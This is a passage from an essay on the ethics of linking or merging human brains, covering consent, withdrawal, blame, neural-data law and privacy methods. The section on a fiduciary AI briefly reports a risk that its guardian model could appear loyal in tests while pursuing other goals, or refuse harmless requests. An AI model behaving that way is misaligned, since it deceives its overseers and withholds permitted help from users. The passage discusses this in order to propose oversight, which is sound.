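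We would learn more from people who could refuse without losing much. If many of them merged anyway, and some left for a while and then chose to return, that would be reasonable evidence that they had found something valuable. Almost nobody could provide this evidence once employers expected their staff to merge.

Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict merging so that nobody feels obliged to do it. They doubt that a ban would work if the gains were large and merging was hard to detect, and they suggest that armies might want the technology too. Shulman argues that a country that banned superorganisms could fall behind one that didn't, so a ban might require worldwide enforcement. He thinks superorganisms would be unusually good at providing that enforcement, so people who wanted a ban because they feared losing their independence might have to rely on superorganisms to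 enforce it.

Governments could instead reduce what people lose by refusing to merge. Suppose one worker stayed separate while the others merged, and a guaranteed income raised that worker's quality of life from 4 to 8. The worker would no longer gain by merging. Some people would still merge to get ahead of rivals who hadn't, but the last holdouts wouldn't have to follow them. However, if merged minds did most of the work, separate people would depend on those minds being willing to keep funding the income.

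## Can anyone consent to shared thinking, and withdraw?

A guaranteed income might leave workers free to refuse a merger, but freedom to refuse is only part of consent. People who agree to medical treatment or research are supposed to understand what it involves, be capable of deciding, and be free from undue pressure. If the arrangement continues, they should also be able to leave it. A link between minds makes all four conditions harder to meet.

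### What consent requires

A surgeon can tell a patient what to expect from a hip replacement because many people have had one. Nobody has merged with another person, and the first reports might not help the next pair much, since the result would depend on whose minds were merged. Merging might also be a transformative experience, like having a first child, and *When Two Become One* mentions an argument that nobody can know enough to choose such a change rationally. That seems too strict, since it might rule out having children. But future parents can at least ask millions of others how it went, and someone considering a merger can't, so being able to stop matters more.

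Albert may be capable of deciding when he first agrees to a link with Bob, but deciding later whether to stay is harder. If linked brains compete until both attend to the same thing, as Sotala and Valpola expect, Bob's strong wish to continue could weaken Albert's wish to leave. Lyreskog and colleagues note that brain links may give people new desires or intentions whose source is unclear. One check would be to disconnect the two men for a week and ask them again. If Albert wanted to stay only while he was connected, the link was probably influencing his answer. If he still wanted to go back, that would be weaker evidence that the wish was his own, since people who quit smoking also want to go back to it for a while.

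Pressure can come from a partner as well as an employer. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. Surgeons removed the implant after the company behind it collapsed, and she described the removal as "taking away a part of me". If Bob came to rely on Albert's brain in the same way, Albert would do him a similar harm by leaving, and so could feel unable to leave even if Bob never threatened him.

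In a larger group, somebody will often want to leave. Suppose that each of 20 linked people has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to leave in a given year, and that their wishes are independent. The chance that at least one of them wants to leave is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A group that couldn't function without every member would therefore have a strong motive to make leaving difficult.

People can validly consent to things they can't undo, such as an amputation. Unlike an amputation, though, a link between minds is ongoing, so the right to leave matters more. Albert could stop sending signals to Bob, but he couldn't take back what Bob had already learned. Even if Bob promised to keep it secret, he couldn't choose to forget it. Some of it might also concern Albert's sister, who never consented to sharing it.

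After a complete merger, Albob could ask for a separation, but no separate Albert would be left to ask. *When Two Become One* also suggests that a more complete merger may require each person to have less control over what they share. If so, as people became more closely joined, they would lose the control they need to leave.

### Slavery or assisted death?

Danaher and Petersen think people should join a hivemind only by consent, and they answer two arguments that this condition makes no sense. One is that consent matters only in an individualist world, so anyone who truly embraces the hivemind has no use for it. Danaher and Petersen accept that consent might eventually stop mattering. But many people now live in an individualist world, and they think those people should respect its moral rules while leaving it. In intermediate groups, where the individual still counts for as much as the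 collective, they think the consent requirement could survive "even if only for legacy reasons".

The idea that consent stops mattering once a society has changed enough is a weak basis for a safeguard, because someone has to judge when that point has been reached. If the collective is the judge, it will decide whether it may absorb people who are still refusing. It would be safer to say that consent matters as long as there is anyone who can refuse.

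The other argument compares joining a hivemind to selling oneself into slavery, which many people think nobody can validly agree to. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is irreversible and leaves people with a sense of individuality but no freedom. A hivemind need not do this. If its members keep enough individuality, they could and should be free to withdraw. If joining dissolves them as individuals, nobody is left to be held captive, and joining is more like assisted death. Anyone who thinks a person can rationally choose to die for the sake of something much more valuable, such as an end to suffering, should accept that a person can rationally choose to dissolve into a hivemind. Joining may even be easier to justify than dying, since parts of the person would continue.

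Their reply doesn't cover a case between these two. Suppose Albert is still a distinct person, but the link has removed his wish to leave, so he will never use his right to withdraw. This is closer to slavery than to death, although Albert doesn't mind. His contentment would count for much more if he had come to enjoy the link than if the link had suppressed his doubts.

The comparison with assisted death also suggests stricter rules than Danaher and Petersen discuss. Countries that allow assisted death usually require repeated requests and an independent assessment, and many restrict it to people who are seriously ill. A healthy person who wanted to merge wouldn't qualify under that restriction. Death also ends a person's suffering, while Albob might suffer for decades because of a decision Albert and Bob made.

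Danaher and Petersen suggest that people try moderate forms of shared life before taking any irreversible step. This is good advice, but someone who had enjoyed seeing through a partner's eyes for an hour would still not know what it was like to no longer be distinct from that partner.

### Merged patients

*When Two Become One* considers what doctors should do when a patient's brain is linked to someone else's. It begins with Sarah, an imaginary patient. She and her partner wear headbands that recognise the brain patterns for "yes", "no" and "I love you", and each hears the other's messages in a copy of the sender's voice. They also use mild electrical stimulation to lift each other's low moods.

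In a darker version of the story, Sarah's partner secretly stimulates her brain whenever she begins to question the relationship. She feels more attached to him and assumes that her feelings have changed naturally. Nothing stops her from leaving, but her partner keeps weakening her wish to leave. According to the paper, this abuse might be easier to prove than ordinary coercive control, which often leaves no record. The law could require manufacturers to show users what the device is doing and to warn them if a partner uses it without permission, though a skilled partner might still hack the software.

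The paper argues that medical ethics doesn't need a new framework as long as doctors can identify each patient's own interests. If two people share an experience and only one wants to talk about it, they have much the same problem as any couple who have been on a trip together. If one wants an antidepressant and the other refuses, doctors must balance two people's interests. If one wants to "divorce", separation may be right, because it is unclear why anyone should have to share their experiences. A fully merged pair with one coherent set of wishes would count as a single patient.

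This approach is less helpful for a pair who are one mind for most of the week but separate into two people for a few hours. In the paper's example, the merged mind wants antidepressants, while one or both of the separate people do not. The paper recommends weighing all three sets of wishes but doesn't say how. Weighting the wishes by hours would favour the merged mind, so two people could lose their say over their own bodies just by spending most of their time merged.

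Albert might try to protect himself with an advance directive, a document recording what a person wants if they become unable to decide. His could ask doctors to disconnect him if the link changed his core values. *When Two Become One* suggests that this probably wouldn't settle the hardest cases. It describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who agrees to brain stimulation on condition that it preserves her personality. The treatment controls her symptoms but makes her more impulsive and changes her interests. Doctors then offer an adjustment that might restore her old personality, but she likes the new one and refuses.

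Albert might reject his own directive in the same way. If doctors enforced it, they would override someone who seemed able to decide for himself. If they didn't, the directive would fail in the situation he wrote it for. He could partly avoid the problem by asking to be disconnected on a fixed date, whether or not he had changed. Nobody would then have to judge his values, and he could decide again while disconnected.

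### A protocol for two people

The following protocol is an untested illustration. Albert and Bob start with single messages and take each new step only if both agree again. They make every agreement while disconnected, and each one lapses after a month unless both renew it. Either man can end an agreement sooner without giving a reason.

| Step | What either man can still stop | What they cannot undo | Who is responsible |
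|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | The next message | Bob knows what the last one said | Albert for sending it, and Bob for what he does about it |
| A shared sense, such as Albert's sight | The signal, at once | Bob remembers what he saw | Each man for his own actions |
| Shared memory | Access to memories they have not yet opened | Each knows what he has already recalled | Whoever reveals a memory or acts on it |
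| A joint decision | The plan, until they carry it out | Its effects | Both, if each approved it while disconnected |

Even a single message can take control away from its receiver. In the cannon game that Rao and colleagues used to link two brains, the signal moved the receiver's hand directly. If Albert moved Bob's hand and it broke a window, Albert would be mainly to blame. The protocol would therefore allow only messages that Bob could ignore.

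Sharing a sense affects other people too. Friends who confide in Albert may not expect Bob to be listening, so Albert should tell them, as he would if he were recording the conversation.

Withdrawal becomes much less effective once the men share memories. After a few months, Bob might not be sure which memories were originally his. If he accused someone of theft because of something Albert had misremembered, he would have a good excuse only if he couldn't have found out whose memory it was. The men should share their memories one at a time, starting with those they wouldn't mind the other keeping for ever.

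Suppose they use the link to choose how to invest £10,000 of shared savings. They would then disconnect, wait a day, and each approve the plan in writing before buying anything. If Bob changed his mind overnight, they would have lost only a day. Surgeons who linked their brains to act within seconds couldn't wait a day, so they would have to agree beforehand on what the pair was allowed to do.

The protocol stops short of a complete merger, because all its rules need two people who can refuse separately.

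### Who answers for a joint act?

Blame would be harder to assign if Albert and Bob acted as one mind, without separate approvals, and then disconnected. Lyreskog and colleagues list several possibilities. The two men might be responsible as a group. Each might be responsible individually, either because he is now a separate person or because he was part of the single agent that acted. Or perhaps nobody is responsible, because that agent no longer exists.

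The last answer would help criminals, who could merge to commit a robbery and separate before the police arrived. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that responsibility might depend on whether the merger is reversible. We would have to treat a permanently joined mind as one individual, but if separate people can re-emerge, we may hold them accountable as members of a group.

They also suggest looking at what each person intended or could foresee. People are responsible for a harm if they meant the joined mind to cause it or could foresee that it would. They are not responsible if they couldn't foresee the harm, or couldn't foresee that they would become part of that mind. This works well for the robbers, who planned their crime before they merged, but if nobody can predict what a merged mind will do, everyone has an excuse.

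A driver who was too drunk to foresee a crash is still to blame, because he chose to drink when he knew he might drive. Similarly, people who knowingly created an unpredictable merged mind could be responsible for taking that risk. They would deserve less blame if they had taken sensible precautions, such as limiting what it could do.

### Proposed rights and existing law

Most law on brain data concerns the organisations that collect it, but some proposed rights go further. In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects information about the mind, and mental integrity protects the mind from harmful interference. Psychological continuity would protect people from changes to their identity that they hadn't agreed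 to. This last one matters most for merging, but it wouldn't settle whether Albert's agreement from last year still counts after the link has changed him.

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues, in *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), raised concerns about privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted neural data to stay private unless people chose to share it, and suggested adding protections to international treaties. They also warned that wiring several brains together would disrupt our understanding of who we are.

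Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had backed the amendment, then sued Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain activity. Emotiv had kept his data for research. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and held that such research needed his specific consent. A court could not order the same deletion if Girardi had sent the information into another person's brain.

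UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain data and other data that can reveal mental states. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation calls for free and informed consent and for people to be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology. It isn't legally binding, but UN News (2025) notes that countries can base their own policies on it. A device that linked two brains would presumably fall under it. However, a right to stop using the device doesn't settle what a former partner may do with what they learned.

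The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively. But it must act case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. In September 2025, senators introduced the MIND Act, a bill that proposed that the FTC study how to protect neural data.

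Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* describes these laws as rules for consumer data. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, finds many of their definitions too narrow because they include the central nervous system but leave out the nerves in the rest of the body. Such a law might not cover a wristband that picks up signals in the forearm. Workplace use is also disputed. Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, reported in August that companies, lawmakers and unions in California were competing to shape the rules for using data from brain sensors.

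| Rule | Does it cover a company's use of brain data? | Does it cover a link between two people? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes, and a court has enforced it | Possibly, because it protects brain activity as well as data |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, but it isn't binding | Probably, but it isn't binding |
| US state privacy laws | Yes, in some states | They cover the company that runs the link, but not the two people |
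| US federal consumer law | Yes, if the use is unfair or deceptive | It covers the company that runs the link, but not the two people |

Older laws would fill some of the gap. Secretly stimulating Sarah's brain might well count as assault, and a contract could require Bob to keep Albert's secrets. Neither would help Albert if Bob kept the secrets but used them to win every argument.

### Are new rights necessary?

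The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued against the proposed neurorights in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). He thinks their supporters treat the brain as too special, and that adding new human rights too freely could weaken existing ones. International law already protects freedom of thought, so lawyers could work out what that requires of people who use neurotechnology. His objection is reasonable, especially for links between individuals, because human rights mainly bind governments. A new right to mental privacy would restrain Bob only if his government also passed a law that applied to him, and it could pass that law without creating the right.

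Solove instead complains that protecting neural data isn't enough to protect the mind, because companies can learn a great deal about what people are thinking from other data about their bodies and behaviour. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) recommends laws based on what people do with the data, partly so that basic research can continue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also worry about blanket rules, because a crude brain recording may reveal little more than other data the law already covers.

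Rules about how information is used would also suit links between people. If Bob threatens to reveal Albert's secret, it hardly matters whether he learned it through an electrode or from a diary. But such rules wouldn't help someone who simply didn't want another person to know the secret.

### An AI with a duty of loyalty

AI would probably interpret the signals in any advanced brain link, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to treat such an AI as a fiduciary. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, must act in someone else's interests because that person depends on them and can't easily check their work. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had already proposed similar duties for online platforms that hold personal data.

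Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that consent is too weak a protection. Someone who types the wrong word can see the mistake, but a person with a brain implant can't check how an AI has interpreted their brain activity. The AI may act within milliseconds and use signals the person isn't aware of. If the AI nudged someone towards a product, they might believe the choice was their own.

In one example, a paralysed person uses an AI to control a robotic arm. The AI might detect the brain preparing to reach before the person was aware of intending to. An AI designed only for speed might move the arm immediately. A fiduciary AI would make the arm more responsive but wait for the conscious intention before moving it.

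The AI would have duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would prevent it from putting a company's profits before the user's welfare. Care would include testing and watching for slow changes in the user's brain. Confidentiality would limit who received the data. A separate "guardian" model would check each proposed action or transfer of data and block any that broke these duties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also drafted a law that would place the same duties on any business that processes neural data and require the business to be able to explain important decisions made with AI.

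They acknowledge that the guardian could fail. It might learn to appear loyal during tests while pursuing other goals in actual use, or refuse so many harmless requests that it was no longer useful. So they also propose independent oversight boards, and companies whose legal structure lets them put users' interests ahead of higher profits. These precautions are essential, since a user who can't check the main AI can't check the guardian either.

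The draft law is written as if each AI serves one consumer, but a link has at least two users. If Albert wanted to close off a memory and Bob wanted to keep exploring it, one AI couldn't be fully loyal to both. Lawyers usually avoid representing both sides of a dispute for the same reason. Albert and Bob could each have their own AI, and the link could carry only what both AIs allowed. But if the two men merged completely, the makers of Albert's AI would have to decide whether it should follow his earlier instructions or the wishes of the merged mind.

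## Can thoughts be shared without exposing the whole mind?

A loyal AI could keep Albert's thoughts from advertisers, but the link would still deliver them to Bob. Sotala and Valpola point out that people keep some thoughts secret out of shame and others on principle. Even someone with nothing to hide usually knows other people's secrets. If Albert's sister has told him about an illness, a link that opens his memory to Bob reveals her secret too.

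A larger group has more secrets to lose and more members through whom they can leak. Sotala and Valpola compare the problem to sharing state secrets, where the recipient might let something slip or be kidnapped and tortured. Suppose that 20 people have merged so fully that breaking into any one of them exposes everything they all know. If an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking into each of them in a year, the chance that everyone's secrets get out is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

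### Where a thought can leak

The partner may receive more than the sender meant to share. The company that runs the link may read the signals, and outsiders such as hackers may get the data from either the partner or the company. A safeguard against one of these leaks can be useless against another. For instance, encryption keeps out a hacker, but the partner has to be able to read what the sender transmits.

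Brain data can reveal private information even if nobody reads a thought directly. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can use brain data collected for one purpose to infer something else. A recording that shows which movement someone is imagining may also show who they are, how tired they are, or whether they are ill. *Protecting Privacy of Users in Brain-Computer Interface Applications* (Agarwal, Dowsley and colleagues, 2019) describes spyware that inferred users' PINs, their months of birth, and whether they recognised certain faces. Another attack shows people an image too briefly for them to notice and records how their brains react.

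Nobody can yet read arbitrary thoughts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a decoder trained on hours of brain scans produces only a rough paraphrase of the words a person has in mind, and that it needs the person's cooperation. But newer models trained on many people's recordings can work on someone new. BrainLM, for example, was trained on 6,700 hours of scans and can predict a new person's age and anxiety without further training. As such models improve, people will be less able to protect their thoughts by refusing to help train a decoder.

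### A lock on inner speech

Today's speech implants are supposed to decode only what a person tries to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these implants could also pick up what a person says silently. The four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex and had lost intelligible speech, three through ALS and one through a stroke.

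Three participants imagined saying sentences made from a 50-word vocabulary, and the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate for two of them ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the brain activity produced by attempted speech. The patterns were similar enough that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance.

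Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked for. Two participants counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen, and a decoder that could produce only number words gave numbers that tended to rise, as they would if someone were counting silently. The participants also thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation. For one of them, the decoder produced about 22 words per verbal prompt, compared with about six when he tried to clear his mind. Because it produced words even then, the word counts don't show how much real thought it had picked up. Most of the output was gibberish, and the decoder never produced complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. The researchers chose not to publish the output, partly to protect the participants' privacy.

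The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was for implants that decode attempted speech. They trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech, and labelled all the inner speech as silence. The decoder could learn the difference because the motor cortex also signals whether a person intends to move. In tests on recorded data, the decoder largely stopped responding to inner speech and still decoded attempted speech about as well as before. The researchers had not yet tested this safeguard in real time.

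Some users prefer inner speech because trying to speak is tiring. For them, Kunz and colleagues built a lock that blocks all output until the user thinks "chittychittybangbang", which rarely comes up in ordinary thought. One participant tested it in 80 trials, half of them with the phrase, and the lock worked correctly in 79 (98.75 per cent). Sentence decoding was much less reliable, with about 43 per cent of the words wrong even with a vocabulary of only 50.

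Eighty trials can't show how often the lock would open by accident in daily life. Even if it never opened in the 40 trials without the phrase, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent, and a person may silently think thousands of sentences a day. Someone who worries about the phrase may also find it hard not to think of it.

Even when locked, the decoder has to process inner speech all the time to detect the phrase, much as a smart speaker has to process every conversation in the room. It takes in everything the electrodes record but outputs only the sentence after the phrase. The lock could stop Albert from telling Bob something by accident, but it wouldn't stop a company or a hacker who could reach the signals before the software blocked them.

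### Keeping recordings from the company

Several other methods limit what a company can learn from brain signals.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding on the user's device | Raw signals | Decoded messages | The messages, and anything on a stolen or hacked device |
| Federated learning | Changes to a model that each device has trained | A shared model | Traces of the recordings in those changes |
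| Secret sharing | Random-looking pieces of each person's data | An agreed result | Whatever the result implies about each person |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted signals | An encrypted result | The result, to whoever holds the key |
| Differential privacy | Data with random noise added | Approximate totals or models | A little about each person, which adds up with repeated use |

Decoding on the device is the simplest approach. If Albert's implant turns his signals into text before sending anything, the company never receives the recordings. But a user's own device can be used to attack other users. *TopoCryptoEEG* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2026) studies systems that confirm a person's identity from EEG. In one existing design, the user's device reduces a recording to a short list of numbers and encrypts it. A server compares this list with the encrypted list it has stored for the person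 the user claims to be, and returns a score for how similar the two lists are.

A dishonest user can read their own list before the device encrypts it, so each score gives them an equation about the other person's list. For a list of 32 numbers, they need 33 scores, one as a reference and 32 to solve for the unknowns. In simulations, this attack worked for all 131 pairs of users, with an average error below 0.2 per cent. A link could have the same weakness. If it showed Bob a score for how similar his feelings were to Albert's, Bob might be able to work out Albert's feelings by varying his own.

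Decoders usually need data from many people. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changes to a server, which combines them. *Personalised federated learning for Riemannian and Euclidean EEG decoding* (2026) describes a version that keeps part of the model on each person's device, where it can adapt to that person's brain. On three sets of recordings of people imagining movements, this version was more accurate than a model trained on all the data in one place.

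The changes can still reveal something about the recordings behind them. Sun and colleagues describe a partial remedy called secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of everyone's changes. This hides each person's changes fairly well in a large group, but it can't hide two partners' changes from each other. If the sum is 8 and Bob contributed 5, he can work out that Albert contributed 3.

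Secret sharing lets people calculate with data that none of them can read. Suppose Albert has a tiredness score of 6. He splits it into 81 and 25, which add up to 106, and everyone agrees to ignore the hundreds. Since he picked the first piece at random, no one can learn anything about the score from either piece alone. People can add and multiply such pieces, then combine them only to reveal the final result. Agarwal and colleagues used this method to estimate how drowsy drivers were from their EEG. Fifteen parties took part without seeing one another's recordings, and the estimates were as accurate as without the protection. Training on more than 16,000 examples took less than six minutes, and each estimate took seconds. This might be fast enough for a drowsiness alarm, but it is too slow for two brains to respond to each other's thoughts.

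Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a review, warned that such methods might be too slow for real-time devices. Newer systems are much faster. Cha, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Encrypted Emotion Recognition Using Homomorphic Encryption*, recognised emotions from encrypted data in a third to half of a second. On a dataset that included EEG, their system was right 86.8 per cent of the time with or without encryption.

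Zeng and colleagues built an identity check that encrypts the recording itself, so the user's device never holds a readable list of numbers. The calculation took 1.6 to 2.0 seconds on an ordinary processor and 14 milliseconds on a graphics processor. In 40 test requests on each of two datasets, encryption never changed the decision. These times exclude sending the data, and confirming an identity is much simpler than decoding speech. Still, the main drawback of encryption now seems to be the computing power it needs rather than a loss of accuracy.

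### Hiding one answer among many

Even if nobody sees the recordings, a published result may reveal something about the people behind it. Differential privacy limits this by adding randomness. Suppose that a large linked group wants to know how many of its members privately wish to leave. Each member flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say yes or no at random. If a share p of the members want to leave, then:

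share who say yes = 0.5p + 0.25

If 40 per cent say yes, p is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, so about 30 per cent want to leave. Someone who wants to leave says yes with a probability of 0.75, and someone who wants to stay does so with a probability of 0.25, so no single answer is conclusive. If Albert says yes, the chance that he wants to leave rises from 30 per cent to about 56 per cent, but he can still attribute his answer to the coin.

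The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), measures how much one answer can reveal. In this case, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

ε = ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

A smaller ε means more privacy. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology under which values of 1 or less count as strong protection, so the coin method comes close to that standard. Apple and Google have used differential privacy in products, according to *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024).

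The method works badly for small groups. With 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 30 per cent is about 6 percentage points, but with 20 people it is about 43, which makes the answer useless. Repeated questions also weaken privacy, because the values of ε add up. If Albert answered ten times with fresh coins and said yes eight times, the chance that he wanted to leave would be above 99 per cent. A link that reported on his mood every second would soon reveal how he felt. His device could save its first answer and repeat it, but that would only make sense for something that doesn't change.

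*Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification* (Gül, Gülümser and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a household-sized group of five, using a model that recognised mental states such as relaxation or concentration from EEG. The study found no statistically clear loss of accuracy with an ε of about 10.4, but that value allows the odds to change by a factor of about 33,000, compared with 3 for the coin. The noise also protected only the final part of the model, which has 325 of its roughly 23,900 parameters. The model had little accuracy to lose, since it was right only about half the time in the main test, or twice as often as chance.

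The noise people add to their contributions tends to cancel out in a larger group, so each person can add more. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, found it hard to keep clinical EEG data useful when the dataset was small and unbalanced.

Another approach is to remove signs of identity from the signals. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) reduced the success of the strongest identification attack to 15.6 per cent, not far above the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine people. It also reduced accuracy in decoding imagined movements by 7 percentage points. This could help strangers who want to pool their recordings, but Bob already knows whose brain he is connected to.

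### Links that carry only some thoughts

The surest way for Albert to keep something from Bob is not to send it. Sun and colleagues argue that a device should process only the information its task requires. A link between two surgeons might carry the positions of their hands but not their moods.

In *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition* (2026), engineers built a wearable device that sends messages by wrist movement through servers that can't read the movements or the messages. A brain link could also be limited to a fixed list of messages. With 16 on the list, each message could carry at most 4 bits (log₂ 16), no matter what else was in the sender's mind. But one message a second would still allow up to 126 million bits a year, so a narrow channel limits how quickly the receiver can learn about the sender more than how much they can eventually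 learn.

Sotala and Valpola suggest copying only part of what someone knows. A teacher might pass on a skill without passing on her desires. They leave open whether this is possible, since knowledge and values may be hard to separate. Secrets may also be hard to separate from knowledge. If a physicist learned part of what she knows from a colleague who spoke in confidence, engineers might not be able to copy her knowledge of physics without also copying her memory of the conversation.

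Two people could also use secret sharing to ask each other awkward questions. Suppose Albert and Bob each privately enter into the link whether they want to start sharing memories, and the link shows them only whether both said yes. If Albert says no, he learns nothing about Bob's answer, because the result would be the same either way. If Albert says yes, he learns Bob's answer, but Bob learns Albert's only if Bob also said yes.

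An AI intermediary could make finer choices about what to share. It could search the memories of Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist for connections, and pass on only what the two had agreed to share. The Habermas Machine already does a simple version of this when it turns private opinions into a group statement.

But the AI would have to read far more than it passed on, so whoever controlled it could learn more than either partner. It would also have to judge which details would give a secret away. To protect Albert's sister, it might have to withhold any sign of his hospital visits and low mood, as well as the name of her illness. Even then, if the link went quiet whenever someone mentioned her, Bob would guess that something was wrong.

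Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and their collaborators discuss "post-symbolic communication" in *Plurality* (2024), a book about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. The term comes from the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and means sharing experience directly instead of describing it in words or other symbols. *Plurality* treats differences between people as valuable, so it presents this sharing as a way for separate people to understand one another better, not as a step towards one mind.

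Putting a thought into words protects privacy because people decide what to leave out. If Albert sent Bob his fear of dogs directly from his mind, he might also send the childhood memory behind it. People could reduce this risk by recording a short experience and reviewing it before choosing whether to share it. The review would slow the exchange, and it would work only if Albert could recognise everything in the recording that Bob might find revealing.

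No filter can control what Bob does with a thought after he receives it. Cryptographers have a partial remedy called a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only its intended recipient, because anyone else knows the recipient could have forged it. If Albert used one to prove to Bob that a memory was real, Bob could still repeat the story but couldn't use the proof to convince anyone else. That helps when a secret is harmful only if people believe it, but it wouldn't help Albert's sister, whose employer might act on a rumour.

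### Privacy inside a merger

Any method that protects Albert from Bob reduces what Bob can learn, which also makes the link less like a merger. In the coin example, if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right 75 per cent of the time carries about 0.19 bits, by the formula used earlier for the linked rats. Adding more randomness would make the answer more private but less informative, and a completely private answer would tell Bob nothing.

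Encryption avoids this trade-off because it can block outsiders without restricting what the partners share. If the security held, two people who merged could have as much privacy from the rest of the world as one person has now. But they couldn't have privacy from each other, because the merger would be incomplete if Albert kept a memory that Bob could never reach.

Albert's memory is private, in the sense that matters here, only if he, and not Bob, can decide when to reveal it. As long as he can, he and Bob are still separate people in at least one respect. Perhaps a merged mind could have closed-off memories too, since no mind is fully open to itself. People forget things, and the halves of a split brain can't share everything they perceive. But a forgotten memory isn't private in this sense, because nobody is choosing to withhold it.

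A partial merger might still allow some privacy. The Hogan twins seem to share some things but not others, and a link might likewise join some senses completely while keeping memories private. But brains learn, so after a year of feeling Albert's heart race at certain names, Bob might know a good deal about memories the link had never sent him. Engineers would have to check what the link transmitted and keep testing what each partner could infer.
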